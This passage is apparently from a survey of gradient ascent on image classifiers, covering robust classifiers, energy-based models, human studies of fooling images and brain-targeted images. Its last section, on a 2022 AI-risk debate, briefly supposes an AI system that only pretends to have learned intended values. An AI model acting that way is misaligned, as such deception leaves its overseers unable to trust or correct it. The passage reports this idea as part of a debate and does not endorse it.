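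Four people and two AI models then saw four images per feature and method, without being told which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was on a scale of 1 to 4. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. The written descriptions also agreed with one another somewhat more for EnergyDPS, though its lead over DiffExplainer was small.

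Only four people rated the images, and they judged clarity, not correctness. Nobody knows the true meaning of these features, and a diffusion model can draw a clear picture whether or not it explains a feature correctly. The similar activation levels ensure only that all the images excite the feature about equally. The study also tested internal features, not class scores. Its researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The static that an ordinary classifier labels "goldfish" is one such pattern, and a method that stays close to natural images will rarely find it.

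## From 2019: classifiers whose gradients produce recognizable images

Hand-made constraints and trained generators both keep gradient ascent from producing static, but they make it harder to tell what the classifier contributed. In 2019, a group at MIT used neither and instead trained classifiers to give the same answer after any small change to a photograph. Plain gradient ascent on these classifiers produced recognizable animals and objects.

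### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each photograph as it is. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of the photograph within a small distance:

```
minimize over the weights:
    average over (x, y) of [ max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]
```

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the greatest length that change may have. For each photograph, the program takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever it strays farther than ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. (ACET runs a similar search around noise images.)

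A linear classifier for two-pixel pictures shows how adversarial training affects the input gradient. Suppose the first pixel is +1 in every picture of class A and −1 in every picture of class B, and the second pixel is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both classify every picture correctly, with scores of +1 and −1. But a change of length 0.2 can lower the score of a class A picture by 0.2 with the first set of weights and by 1.02 with the second, which is enough to misclassify it. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the second weight, while ordinary training can leave it large. Gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so with (1, 5) it mostly changes the pixel that never varies in real pictures, as with the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin, while with (1, 0) it changes only the pixel that separates the classes.

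### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, with seven gradient steps per photograph and ε = 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a change of about 0.008 in every value, or two of the 255 brightness levels. To make an image of class y, they then solved

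```
minimize over x:  loss(x, y)    subject to  ||x − x₀|| ≤ r
```

where x₀ is the starting image. The loss is cross-entropy, so this is ascent on the confidence. On ImageNet they took 60 steps of length 1 with r = 40, about 13 times the distance used in training. On CIFAR-10 they took 60 steps of length 0.5 with r = 30, so the steps could only just reach the limit. They used no blur, random shifts or learned prior, and the samples they published were random rather than hand-picked.

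Santurkar and colleagues drew the starting image x₀ from a multivariate normal distribution with the same average and covariances as the training images of class y. For ImageNet, they fitted the distribution to photographs shrunk to 56 by 56 pixels, or 9,408 numbers, and enlarged each draw. A class has only about 1,281 photographs, so every draw is the class average plus a random blend of those photographs' differences from it. The starting image already contains the colors and rough layout of the class, but no sharp outlines.

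The researchers compared their images with those of two GANs using the Inception Score, which is computed with a separate ImageNet classifier. The score is high when that classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
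| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, then the best generator, but a much worse FID, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the scoring classifier is likely to classify them confidently. The Inception Score therefore measures much the same thing that the ascent maximizes, and FID is the fairer comparison.

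### How much the start contributes

Santurkar and colleagues give no score for the starting images alone, but later work shows that the start can matter a great deal. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists FIDs of 30.74 and 177.92 for the same robust CIFAR-10 classifier with two different starts, both of which used information from the training data.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, started from real photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes and looked for the number of ascent steps that gave the best FID. For one robust classifier, a ConvNeXt, the best number was zero, because ascent only worsened the untouched photographs' FID of 44.46. A moderate FID can therefore come largely from the starting photographs. For a second classifier, 11 steps improved the FID to 37.33, and for a ResNet-50,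 13 steps improved it to 15.12.

Recognizable content doesn't need such help. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the last layer before the class scores, whose values they call the representation R(x). They took a photograph and changed a second image until its representation matched:

```
minimize over δ:  || R(start + δ) − R(photograph) ||
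```

With an ordinary ResNet-50, this produced images whose representations matched the photograph's almost exactly but which still looked like the starting image. With a robust ResNet-50, the result resembled the photograph, even when the starting image was Gaussian noise and the photograph showed something from outside the training classes. This is an easier task than generating an image of a class without a photograph to match, though, because the target representation contains information about a particular photograph.

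Engstrom and colleagues also maximized single values of R(x), starting from noise, photographs or plain gray. The robust network produced easily recognizable patterns, and maximizing a given value produced the same pattern from every starting image. The test photographs for which that value was highest also showed the pattern. The ordinary network produced images that were meaningless to people.

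"Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" describes robustness as a prior on what the network learns. People choose which changes to an image the network must ignore, and they choose changes that people ignore too. Human preference is now applied during training instead of during the ascent, so the pictures can't be the result of a blur or penalty added afterward. But they show what a robust classifier has learned, and an ordinary classifier may have learned something else.

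### Real features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain both robust features, which survive small changes, and non-robust features, which predict the label well but which a tiny change can reverse. An ordinary classifier uses both, because both lower its loss.

They tested this by altering photographs slightly so that a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabeling the photographs to match. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabeled. But a new classifier trained on it did well on ordinary test photographs, so the small alterations must have contained information that helps identify the real classes. They also built a dataset that kept only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier with some robustness.

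If this is right, static that an ordinary network labels "goldfish" may contain real but fragile features of goldfish. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, disputes that such features are useful in general, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that add a feature of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

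In the 2014 transfer tests, two networks often gave an evolved image the same label, but they were rarely both highly confident in it. These results are consistent with the images containing a mixture of features from the data and accidents of a network's weights. But those images came from CPPNs, and nobody in these studies sorted the static produced by pixel ascent into these two kinds.

### Class scores as a model of images

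A second line of work gives the classifier a model of p(x) instead of making it robust. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the class scores already define one:

```
p(x, c) = exp(S_c) / Z
p(x)    = ( exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + ... + exp(S_K) ) / Z
```

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all images add up to one. Nobody can compute it, but it cancels in the ratio of two images' probabilities. It also cancels in p(x, c) / p(x), which is the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's answers don't change. Subtracting 100 from every score of an image doesn't change the softmax either, but it divides p(x) by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Grathwohl and colleagues use the overall level of an image's scores to represent how common the image is.

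Their definition also changes the meaning of pixel ascent. The gradient of log p(x) is now Σ_k p_k × (gradient of S_k). The gradient of log p_c equals the gradient of S_c minus exactly this sum, so when Bayes' rule adds the two, the sum cancels:

```
gradient of log p(x|c) = gradient of S_c
```

Gradient ascent on a class score therefore increases p(x|c), provided that the p(x) in the scores describes real images. In an ordinary classifier, such as Shah's for apple leaves, p(x) doesn't necessarily describe real images.

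The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) trains a classifier's scores both to classify images and to model their probability, p(x). One part of its loss is cross-entropy. The other raises p(x) for training photographs and lowers it for images drawn from the model itself. To draw an image, the program usually starts from one it made earlier, but 5% of the time it starts from uniform noise. It then takes 20 Langevin steps, each of which follows the gradient of log p(x) and adds random noise. At this step size, the noise should in theory have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, so the procedure is close to plain gradient ascent.

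On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same design. Most of the loss came from removing batch normalization, a standard component, rather than from modeling p(x). Removing it alone raised the error rate from 4.2% to 6.4%. JEM's images had a worse FID than those of a GAN of the time, 38.4 against 25.5. Their Inception Score of 8.76 was higher than the GAN's 8.59, but it was calculated from the tenth of the samples with the highest confidence. Without that selection it was about 7.8.

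Grathwohl and colleagues also repeated the test of Schott and colleagues, starting from noise and raising the probability of "car" above 90%. The ordinary network produced unstructured noise. A robust classifier of the kind Santurkar and colleagues used produced images with some structure, but they were still unrealistic. JEM's images showed recognizable parts of cars. The test covers only one class and a handful of pictures, but it compares all three kinds of classifier without using a starting point fitted to photographs. Under those conditions, the robust classifier's images were noticeably worse than the published ImageNet samples would suggest.

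However, JEM's confidence alone does not reliably distinguish photographs from noise. JEM assigned higher confidence to untouched uniform noise than to a test photograph in 59% of comparisons, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a low p(x) would expose strange images. JEM's p(x) separated the same noise from photographs perfectly, but for a blank image, the usual starting point of pixel ascent, it fell near the middle of the range for photographs.

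Training JEM was also difficult because it regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart from a saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate or take more Langevin steps. They noticed that images from short sampling runs almost always looked like frogs and those from long runs like cars, which they considered a fault of the sampling method.

### Joining the two methods

Most of JEM's successors kept the sampling loop and made it faster or more stable. SADA-JEM (2023) lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 9.41, but small changes to an input image could still easily fool it. EGC (2023) switched to a diffusion model and produced even better images.

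Yin and colleagues replaced the Langevin sampling with adversarial training. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from a robust classifier and continues the usual adversarial training. At the same time, it runs gradient ascent from unrelated photographs toward a random class and uses the p(x) part of the scores to train the network to distinguish the resulting images from real training images. DAT resembles the 2014 attempt to retrain networks on fooling images, except that it makes new ones by gradient ascent at every training step. It also works like a GAN whose discriminator also generates the images.

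The table shows Yin and colleagues' results. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. The change an attack makes to an image can have a length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.41 |
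| CIFAR-10, adversarial training only | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, DAT | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, EGC | 78.9% | 13.6% | 6.05 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training only (ResNet-50) | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, DAT (ResNet-50) | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training only (ConvNeXt) | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet, DAT (ConvNeXt) | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.29 |

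The network reaches an FID of 3.29 in 36 steps, which is better than the 4.59 that Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model reaches in 250. Newer generators in the same comparison reach 1.73. The ConvNeXt's gain in robust accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only its second training guarded against the kind of change used in the test. The first guarded against changes limited at each pixel separately.

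These images also start from real photographs of other things, so the best figures don't apply to a blank start. Yin and colleagues report that training from pure noise gives equal accuracy and "reasonable" image quality. DAT generated better images than RATIO, an earlier robust classifier trained to give unfamiliar images low confidence. But it was generally worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and it was overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

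EB-JDAT, a 2025 method by Jiang and colleagues, keeps the Langevin sampling and also trains the network to give a photograph and its altered copy similar values of p(x). On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.4% accuracy, 66.3% robust accuracy and an FID of 27.42. The attacks used to test it could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so the robust accuracy isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

### Why the gradients look like something

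Researchers call input gradients that match what people see "perceptually aligned". The MIT group argues that adversarial training removes the features people can't see, so gradient ascent can only strengthen visible ones. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues support the claim that training removes these features, but they don't show why the remaining ones should form coherent objects.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Realistic images form a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head slightly, move along this surface, while others, such as adding static, leave it. The paper proves that, for very small noise, a classifier's gradient runs along the surface exactly to the degree that the classifier is insensitive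 to changes that leave the surface. In the two-pixel example, the surface is the line where the second pixel is 0, and shrinking the second weight turns the gradient toward that line.

Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce sensitivity to changes that leave the surface more than sensitivity to changes along it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the classifier needs only the sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. To check, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure to be robust. With the least pressure, the networks were more sensitive to changes that left the surface. As the pressure grew, that sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. With still more pressure, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

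The gradients looked most like a diffusion model's at an intermediate level of robustness, and less like them as robustness increased further. This is evidence against the idea that more robustness always means better pictures. The comparison is indirect, because a diffusion model gives the gradient of log p(x|y) and a classifier gives the gradient of p(y|x). Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect.

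The remaining explanation connects adversarial training to JEM. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) proposes that the altered photographs in adversarial training serve as JEM's drawn samples, so the classifier learns something about p(x) even though this isn't an explicit goal of its training. *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Li and Rohde (also 2022), showed that training a network to tell real images from other images that have been adversarially altered teaches it where real images lie, though not how common each is. Jiang and colleagues found supporting evidence by switching off parts of their method. The FID was 173.53 with robust classification alone and fell to 42.57 when they also matched p(x) between photographs and altered copies. But the first run broke down partway through training, so the comparison is uneven.

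The geometric account has the clear advantage that it also covers training without adversarial examples. Srinivas and colleagues got the same pattern from two such methods, one that penalizes large gradients and one that averages over random noise. The account that treats altered photographs as negative samples can't explain those results. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, since a classifier with a good model of p(x) would also capture which directions leave the surface.

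All three imply that an ordinary classifier's gradient may reveal little about what the classifier has learned. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change such gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or accuracy. For the gradients of the class scores, one can do this by adding the same function of the image to every score, because the added function cancels out in the softmax.

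### What it costs and what is still missing

Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 96.1% accuracy, while nine versions of adversarial training reached between 82.3% and 87.7%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 80.7% and the adversarial versions between 54.7% and 64.9%. The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was only 45% accurate. Milder adversarial training may be enough for making images, since *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier that is trained against smaller changes and keeps a high accuracy. In DAT, longer ascent during training improved the ResNet-50's FID from 6.87 to 5.28 but lowered its accuracy further, from 61.3% to 56.0%.

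Robust classifiers also give lower confidence to real photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that they typically give 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A robust classifier therefore gives higher confidence to a car image that pixel ascent has pushed to 90% than to most photographs of cars. Images from one of DAT's ImageNet networks had an Inception Score of 358, above the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real photographs, though the image sizes differed. Yin and colleagues attribute DAT's high scores to ascent on the confidence. Such images are exaggerated examples of a class, and they need not vary as much as photographs do.

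The ascent has no randomness, so all the variety comes from the starting image. In theory, DAT's training also makes every realistic image equally probable, so the model can't learn which kinds of goldfish picture are common or rare. Yin and colleagues think that stopping after a limited number of steps restores some of the natural variety, but they don't report a separate measure of variety.

Detail is missing for a related reason. Srinivas and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier's gradient is zero in the parts of an image that don't help to tell the classes apart. Ascent on such a classifier would draw the bird and leave the branch unchanged. When Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to enlarge small photographs, the results were sharpest in the regions relevant to the class. If the background helps to tell the classes apart, ascent may change the background instead.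 Santurkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on the change to each pixel. It seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and ascent on it failed to turn zebras into horses.

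## From 2019: what people see in these images

Researchers who called these images unrecognizable, including Nguyen and colleagues, mostly relied on their own impressions. Psychologists began to test the claim in 2019 and soon disagreed, partly because they asked people different questions and showed them different images.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people online that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. They recruited about 200 people for each experiment. The main experiments used 48 of the abstract CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had made to fool AlexNet, using evolutionary search rather than gradient ascent.

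In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and a random label from the other 47. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 patterns. Color alone could explain some of this, since a golden blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel. A second group therefore chose between AlexNet's top two labels for each pattern, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They still favored the first, but less strongly.

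A third group chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of the participants chose the same label as AlexNet more often than expected by chance. The result was similar when Zhou and Firestone did not mention the machine and asked only "What is this?", with the same 48 labels.

Zhou and Firestone also tested eight static-like images from the directly encoded evolutionary search. People saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, then picked the best match from the eight images. They matched each image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. According to Zhou and Firestone, a close look at this static often reveals a small object near the middle.

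### Different labels, different images

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement than the 88% suggests. In the 48-label experiments, a person counted as agreeing with AlexNet if they matched it on at least two of 48 patterns, and half of the people with exactly one match counted too. By that rule, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. The average person matched AlexNet on about five patterns, and none of the 335 people who had the full list of labels matched it on half of the patterns.

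Five matches is still almost five times as many as guessing would give. But the agreement was uneven. A few patterns, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the class itself, while agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a color or a shape to rule out the wrong labels. One pattern, for example, is a glowing orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other labels are random, but less obvious if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". For ten patterns, replacing random alternatives with similar-looking ones lowered agreement from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked these alternatives to be confusing, but the network also had them among its 1,000 classes and was still more than 99% confident. With the same alternatives,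 people would still have easily recognized a photograph of a volcano.

The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five patterns for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked volunteers which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed those patterns to two new groups. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

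People did only slightly better than guessing on patterns evolved to fool a digit classifier, and no better than guessing on the static-like versions. Yet in the 2014 transfer tests, two networks often agreed on the label for an evolved digit image.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People picked that label less often than chance when the alternatives were similar-looking, and they agreed with one another more than with the networks. The test was somewhat biased against agreement with the networks, because one of the researchers had first removed any images that looked like their class.

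Only one of these experiments used pixel ascent. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned more than 99% confidence to a chosen class. They then showed 200 people three of the resulting images at a time, along with photographs of one class, and asked which image contained that class. People performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

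| Task | How the images were made | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, one random | Evolution, CPPN | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | Evolution, CPPN | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels | Evolution, CPPN | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Four labels, three random | Evolution, CPPN | 49.8% | 25% |
| Four labels, three similar-looking | Evolution, CPPN | 28.5% | 25% |
| Match a class to one of eight images | Evolution, direct encoding | 29.0% | 12.5% |
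| Match a class to one of three images | Pixel ascent from noise | at chance | 33.3% |

The last row is the most direct evidence on plain pixel ascent, and it supports the original claim that people can't recognize the images. It may not apply to every blank start, though. The runs stopped soon after confidence passed 99%, so the images probably still contained much of their starting noise. That noise could hide faint features that a longer run from a gray image would show.

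Newer work also suggests caution about absolute rates. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether pictures from an image generator were the same as real scenes. They said "same" 29.4% of the time in one experiment and 54.5% in another, although both experiments used the same generator and participant pool.

### Naming an image without a list

Picking "bagel" from a list is much easier than looking at a golden blob and thinking of a bagel. Neither group measured how often people would come up with the network's label on their own. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily do so without some idea of the options, and pointed out that a classifier also has to pick from a list. People can also say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, but an ordinary classifier's output doesn't distinguish between the two.

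Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, let people reject every label. They used pixel ascent from white noise to make images that two digit classifiers, A and B, would classify differently. To get an image that A classifies as a 7 and B as a 3, they maximized

```
min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) )
```

Since this is the smallest of four numbers, it is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. People can't agree with both classifiers, so any answer they give is evidence against at least one.

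Golan and colleagues made such images for every pairing of nine classifiers. Thirty people rated 720 of them, along with 100 real digits. For each image, they gave a separate probability that each of the ten digits was present, and they could set all ten probabilities to zero.

When both classifiers were ordinary discriminative models, the researchers generally found the images meaningless, even if one of the two had also trained on pictures that weren't digits. When one classifier was discriminative and the other was ABS, which has a separate generative network for each digit, the image was almost always readable as the digit ABS had classified it as. ABS also predicted the 30 people's ratings best. These results are much better evidence for ABS than the few pictures in its original paper. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 classes, JEM, which learns p(x) along with the labels, was the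 best predictor. No model fully explained what people saw.

### Matching a photograph inside the network

Pixel ascent for a class optimizes only that class's score. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a stricter target in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They generated model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same internal values in a network as a particular photograph. The name comes from metamers, physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same color.

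Engstrom and colleagues had matched photographs this way in 2019, in the last layer before the class scores. Feather and colleagues started from noise, did the same at many layers, and tested whether people could recognize the results. They used 400 photographs and took 24,000 steps for each image. They kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its internal values matched the photograph's far better than an unrelated picture's would. People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories, such as bear, knife and truck.

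Images that matched an early layer closely resembled the photograph. People recognized fewer of the images that matched later layers, and their accuracy at the last layers was close to chance for all ten ordinary networks in the main tests. Many of these last images looked like noise, but the network recognized them as well as it recognized the photographs. It had discarded differences that people still use to tell a bear from noise.

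Adversarial training helped in every case tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not help, so the benefit doesn't come just from training on noisier pictures. Even with adversarial training, people recognized fewer of the late-layer images than of the original photographs. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty to an ordinary network also helped, but less than adversarial training.

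More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognizable images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognizability were not significantly correlated. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. One smoothed its internal values before downsampling them, and the other had a first stage that imitated the primary visual cortex. People recognized the first network's images much more often.

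The researchers also gave each network's images to the other networks, which generally failed to recognize late-layer images from an ordinary ResNet-50 but did better with images from robust networks. Across 219 layers from many networks, other networks largely recognized the same images that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some image differences that other networks respond to, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

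This correlation seems to conflict with the 20 evolved images that nearly all networks labeled alike and people didn't. But part of the correlation must come from the early layers among the 219, whose images look like photographs to everyone. A second network is therefore useful for screening images but can't replace a test with people.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to make small changes to photographs that strongly altered which category people saw. Researchers had presumed that people were insensitive to changes this small. The results show that people and robust networks are sensitive to some of the same changes. Because the images began as photographs, they don't show whether people can recognize anything in images made from noise.

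### Images optimized for the brain

If people and networks share visual features, an image that excites those features in a network should also excite the brain. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019) tested this in monkeys. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network-based model of V4, a mid-level visual area, to synthesize images that pushed the activity of chosen recording sites above its naturally occurring levels.

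In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did something similar in people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They ran movie frames through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and collected about 78,000 internal values per frame. They fitted a weighted sum of these values to predict each voxel's response in people who had watched the same clips. The weighted sum acts as one more layer of the network, so backpropagation can carry the gradient from a predicted brain response to the pixels.

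Images for each of five brain regions started from gray and went through 2,500 steps of gradient ascent on the pixels, with the Fourier parameterization and small random rotations, crops and changes of scale. The objective subtracted what the five regions had in common, so that the images would favor one region over the others. Images for a region that responds to faces contained recognizable parts of faces, and those for a region that responds to places looked like scenes.

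They then showed the images to people in the scanner. In each of the two people whose results they report separately, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one region in the other. Images based on the average of four people also worked in four other people, with significant differences in three regions.

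The facial parts can't have come from the constraints, so they came from the classifier's features and the weights fitted to the brain data. ImageNet classifiers therefore compute features that the human visual system responds to. But a brain region can respond strongly to an image that the person couldn't name, and the descriptions of the images are the researchers' own.

Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, used images that didn't depict anything. They optimized 16 noise images through GoogLeNet so that each of 12 layers would group them differently by similarity. The images produced stable patterns of brain activity in 30 people. For nine of the layers, some part of the brain grouped the images in a similar way. Earlier work with photographs had led the researchers to expect these parts to follow the order of the layers,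 but they did not.

This partial overlap helps explain how the same kind of network can be used to make images that activate a face region of the brain and can also classify noise as a bear. The brain studies look for features that the network and the brain share, while metamers reveal differences that people see but that don't affect the network's response. Across 26 visual networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network predicted brain responses and how well people recognized its metamers.

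Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, replaced the classifier with networks trained from random weights, without category labels, to predict fMRI responses to photographs of everyday scenes. They then ran gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from noise, with no constraint to make the images look natural. The images still contained face-like arrangements of circles for the face region, letter-like strokes for a region that responds to words, and window-like shapes for a region that responds to places. Different starting noise gave similar results.

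The design of these networks may have helped, since they shrink images by averaging neighboring values, which spreads the gradient evenly. Khosla and Wehbe didn't show the images to anyone in a scanner, so the strong responses are only predictions. They also trained a network for the face region after removing every photograph that contained a person. It still predicted strong responses to heads, but pixel ascent on it produced concentric circles.

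## From 2022: the dispute over the most face-like image

In 2022, images like these became part of a debate about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A common argument for that risk assumes that people will build goal-pursuing systems more capable than any human. It holds that if those goals differ even slightly from human values, the systems could produce a future with almost nothing of value in it. The risk then depends heavily on how closely a machine can learn a complicated human concept. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used artificial faces as evidence that a machine can learn one very closely.

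### Faces with noses

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that value is fragile. In one of his examples, someone specifies human values for a machine but leaves out boredom, and the machine fills the future with repetitions of one otherwise perfect moment. Grace objects that this example removes a component of value altogether, so it gives little evidence about smaller errors.

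Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks human. But image generators rarely make that mistake. Grace showed eight unselected pictures from a website of artificial faces and reported that almost none of the site's faces are visibly malformed, though one had been neon green goo. Grace expects a network that learns from many examples to make smaller errors than a child drawing a face from memory, who might leave out the nose, or a person listing human values from memory, who might leave out boredom.

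Grace also argues that the errors don't have to be zero. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went, so there is a region of acceptable values rather than a single point. Grace expects the distance d between the intended values and the learned ones to shrink with more training data, unless the system understands its situation and only pretends to have learned the intended values, in which case d could be any size. Grace returned to the fragility of value in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

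### What would the most face-like image be?

Ronny Fernandez, who found the sections on values the strongest part of the post, asked several people on Twitter what they thought of it. One was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. On faces, Soares wrote only "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing they can produce doesn't look much like a human face. He had other objections too, including doubts about whether anyone could get a system to aim at a human concept it had learned.

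Readers of Grace's post soon disagreed about what "maximally face-like" meant. The website uses StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a code of random numbers into a face without searching for a high face score. One commenter therefore looked at the generator's most central output instead. The codes come from a normal distribution, so the most probable code is all zeros. The commenter posted the picture that StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version, makes from this code, and described such pictures as perfectly normal faces. StyleGAN2's codes have 512 numbers, and nearly all random codes lie about 22.6 units from zero, so the generator was trained on practically no codes near the center.

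Another reader pointed out that the most probable code need not give the most probable image, because many codes can lead to similar images. They suggested using a generator that can calculate each image's density, and expected the densest image to be another ordinary face. Karczewski and colleagues' later results with diffusion models make that doubtful. In their test, blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density, so the densest image may be a smooth blur.

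Soares's defenders meant the image that scores highest on a network that rates how face-like images are, which one would look for by gradient ascent on the pixels. Neither of the other two readings involves such a score. Several defenders suggested using a GAN's discriminator as the network. One predicted that the result would look at least as strange as Google's 2015 images from *Inceptionism*, but had not tried it.

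A discriminator is an awkward choice of judge, though. An ideal one gives an image x the probability

```
p_real(x) / ( p_real(x) + p_generated(x) )
```

If the generator were perfect, the discriminator would give every face a score of 50%. By the end of training, neither the photographs nor the generated faces include static, so the discriminator's score for static could be almost anything. A high score means an image looks more like a photograph than like the generator's work, which isn't the same as looking very much like a face. A classifier that separates faces from everything else would be closer to what Soares described.

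Porres (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Discriminator Synthesis*, using gradient ascent on pixels with the discriminators of several StyleGAN2 models, some trained on faces. But the ascent mostly started from a photograph of a face, and it raised the activity of internal layers instead of the final real-or-fake score. The last layers before that score added little of interest. The example that started from noise used a discriminator trained on satellite pictures. Porres made the images as art, and they don't settle the prediction about faces.

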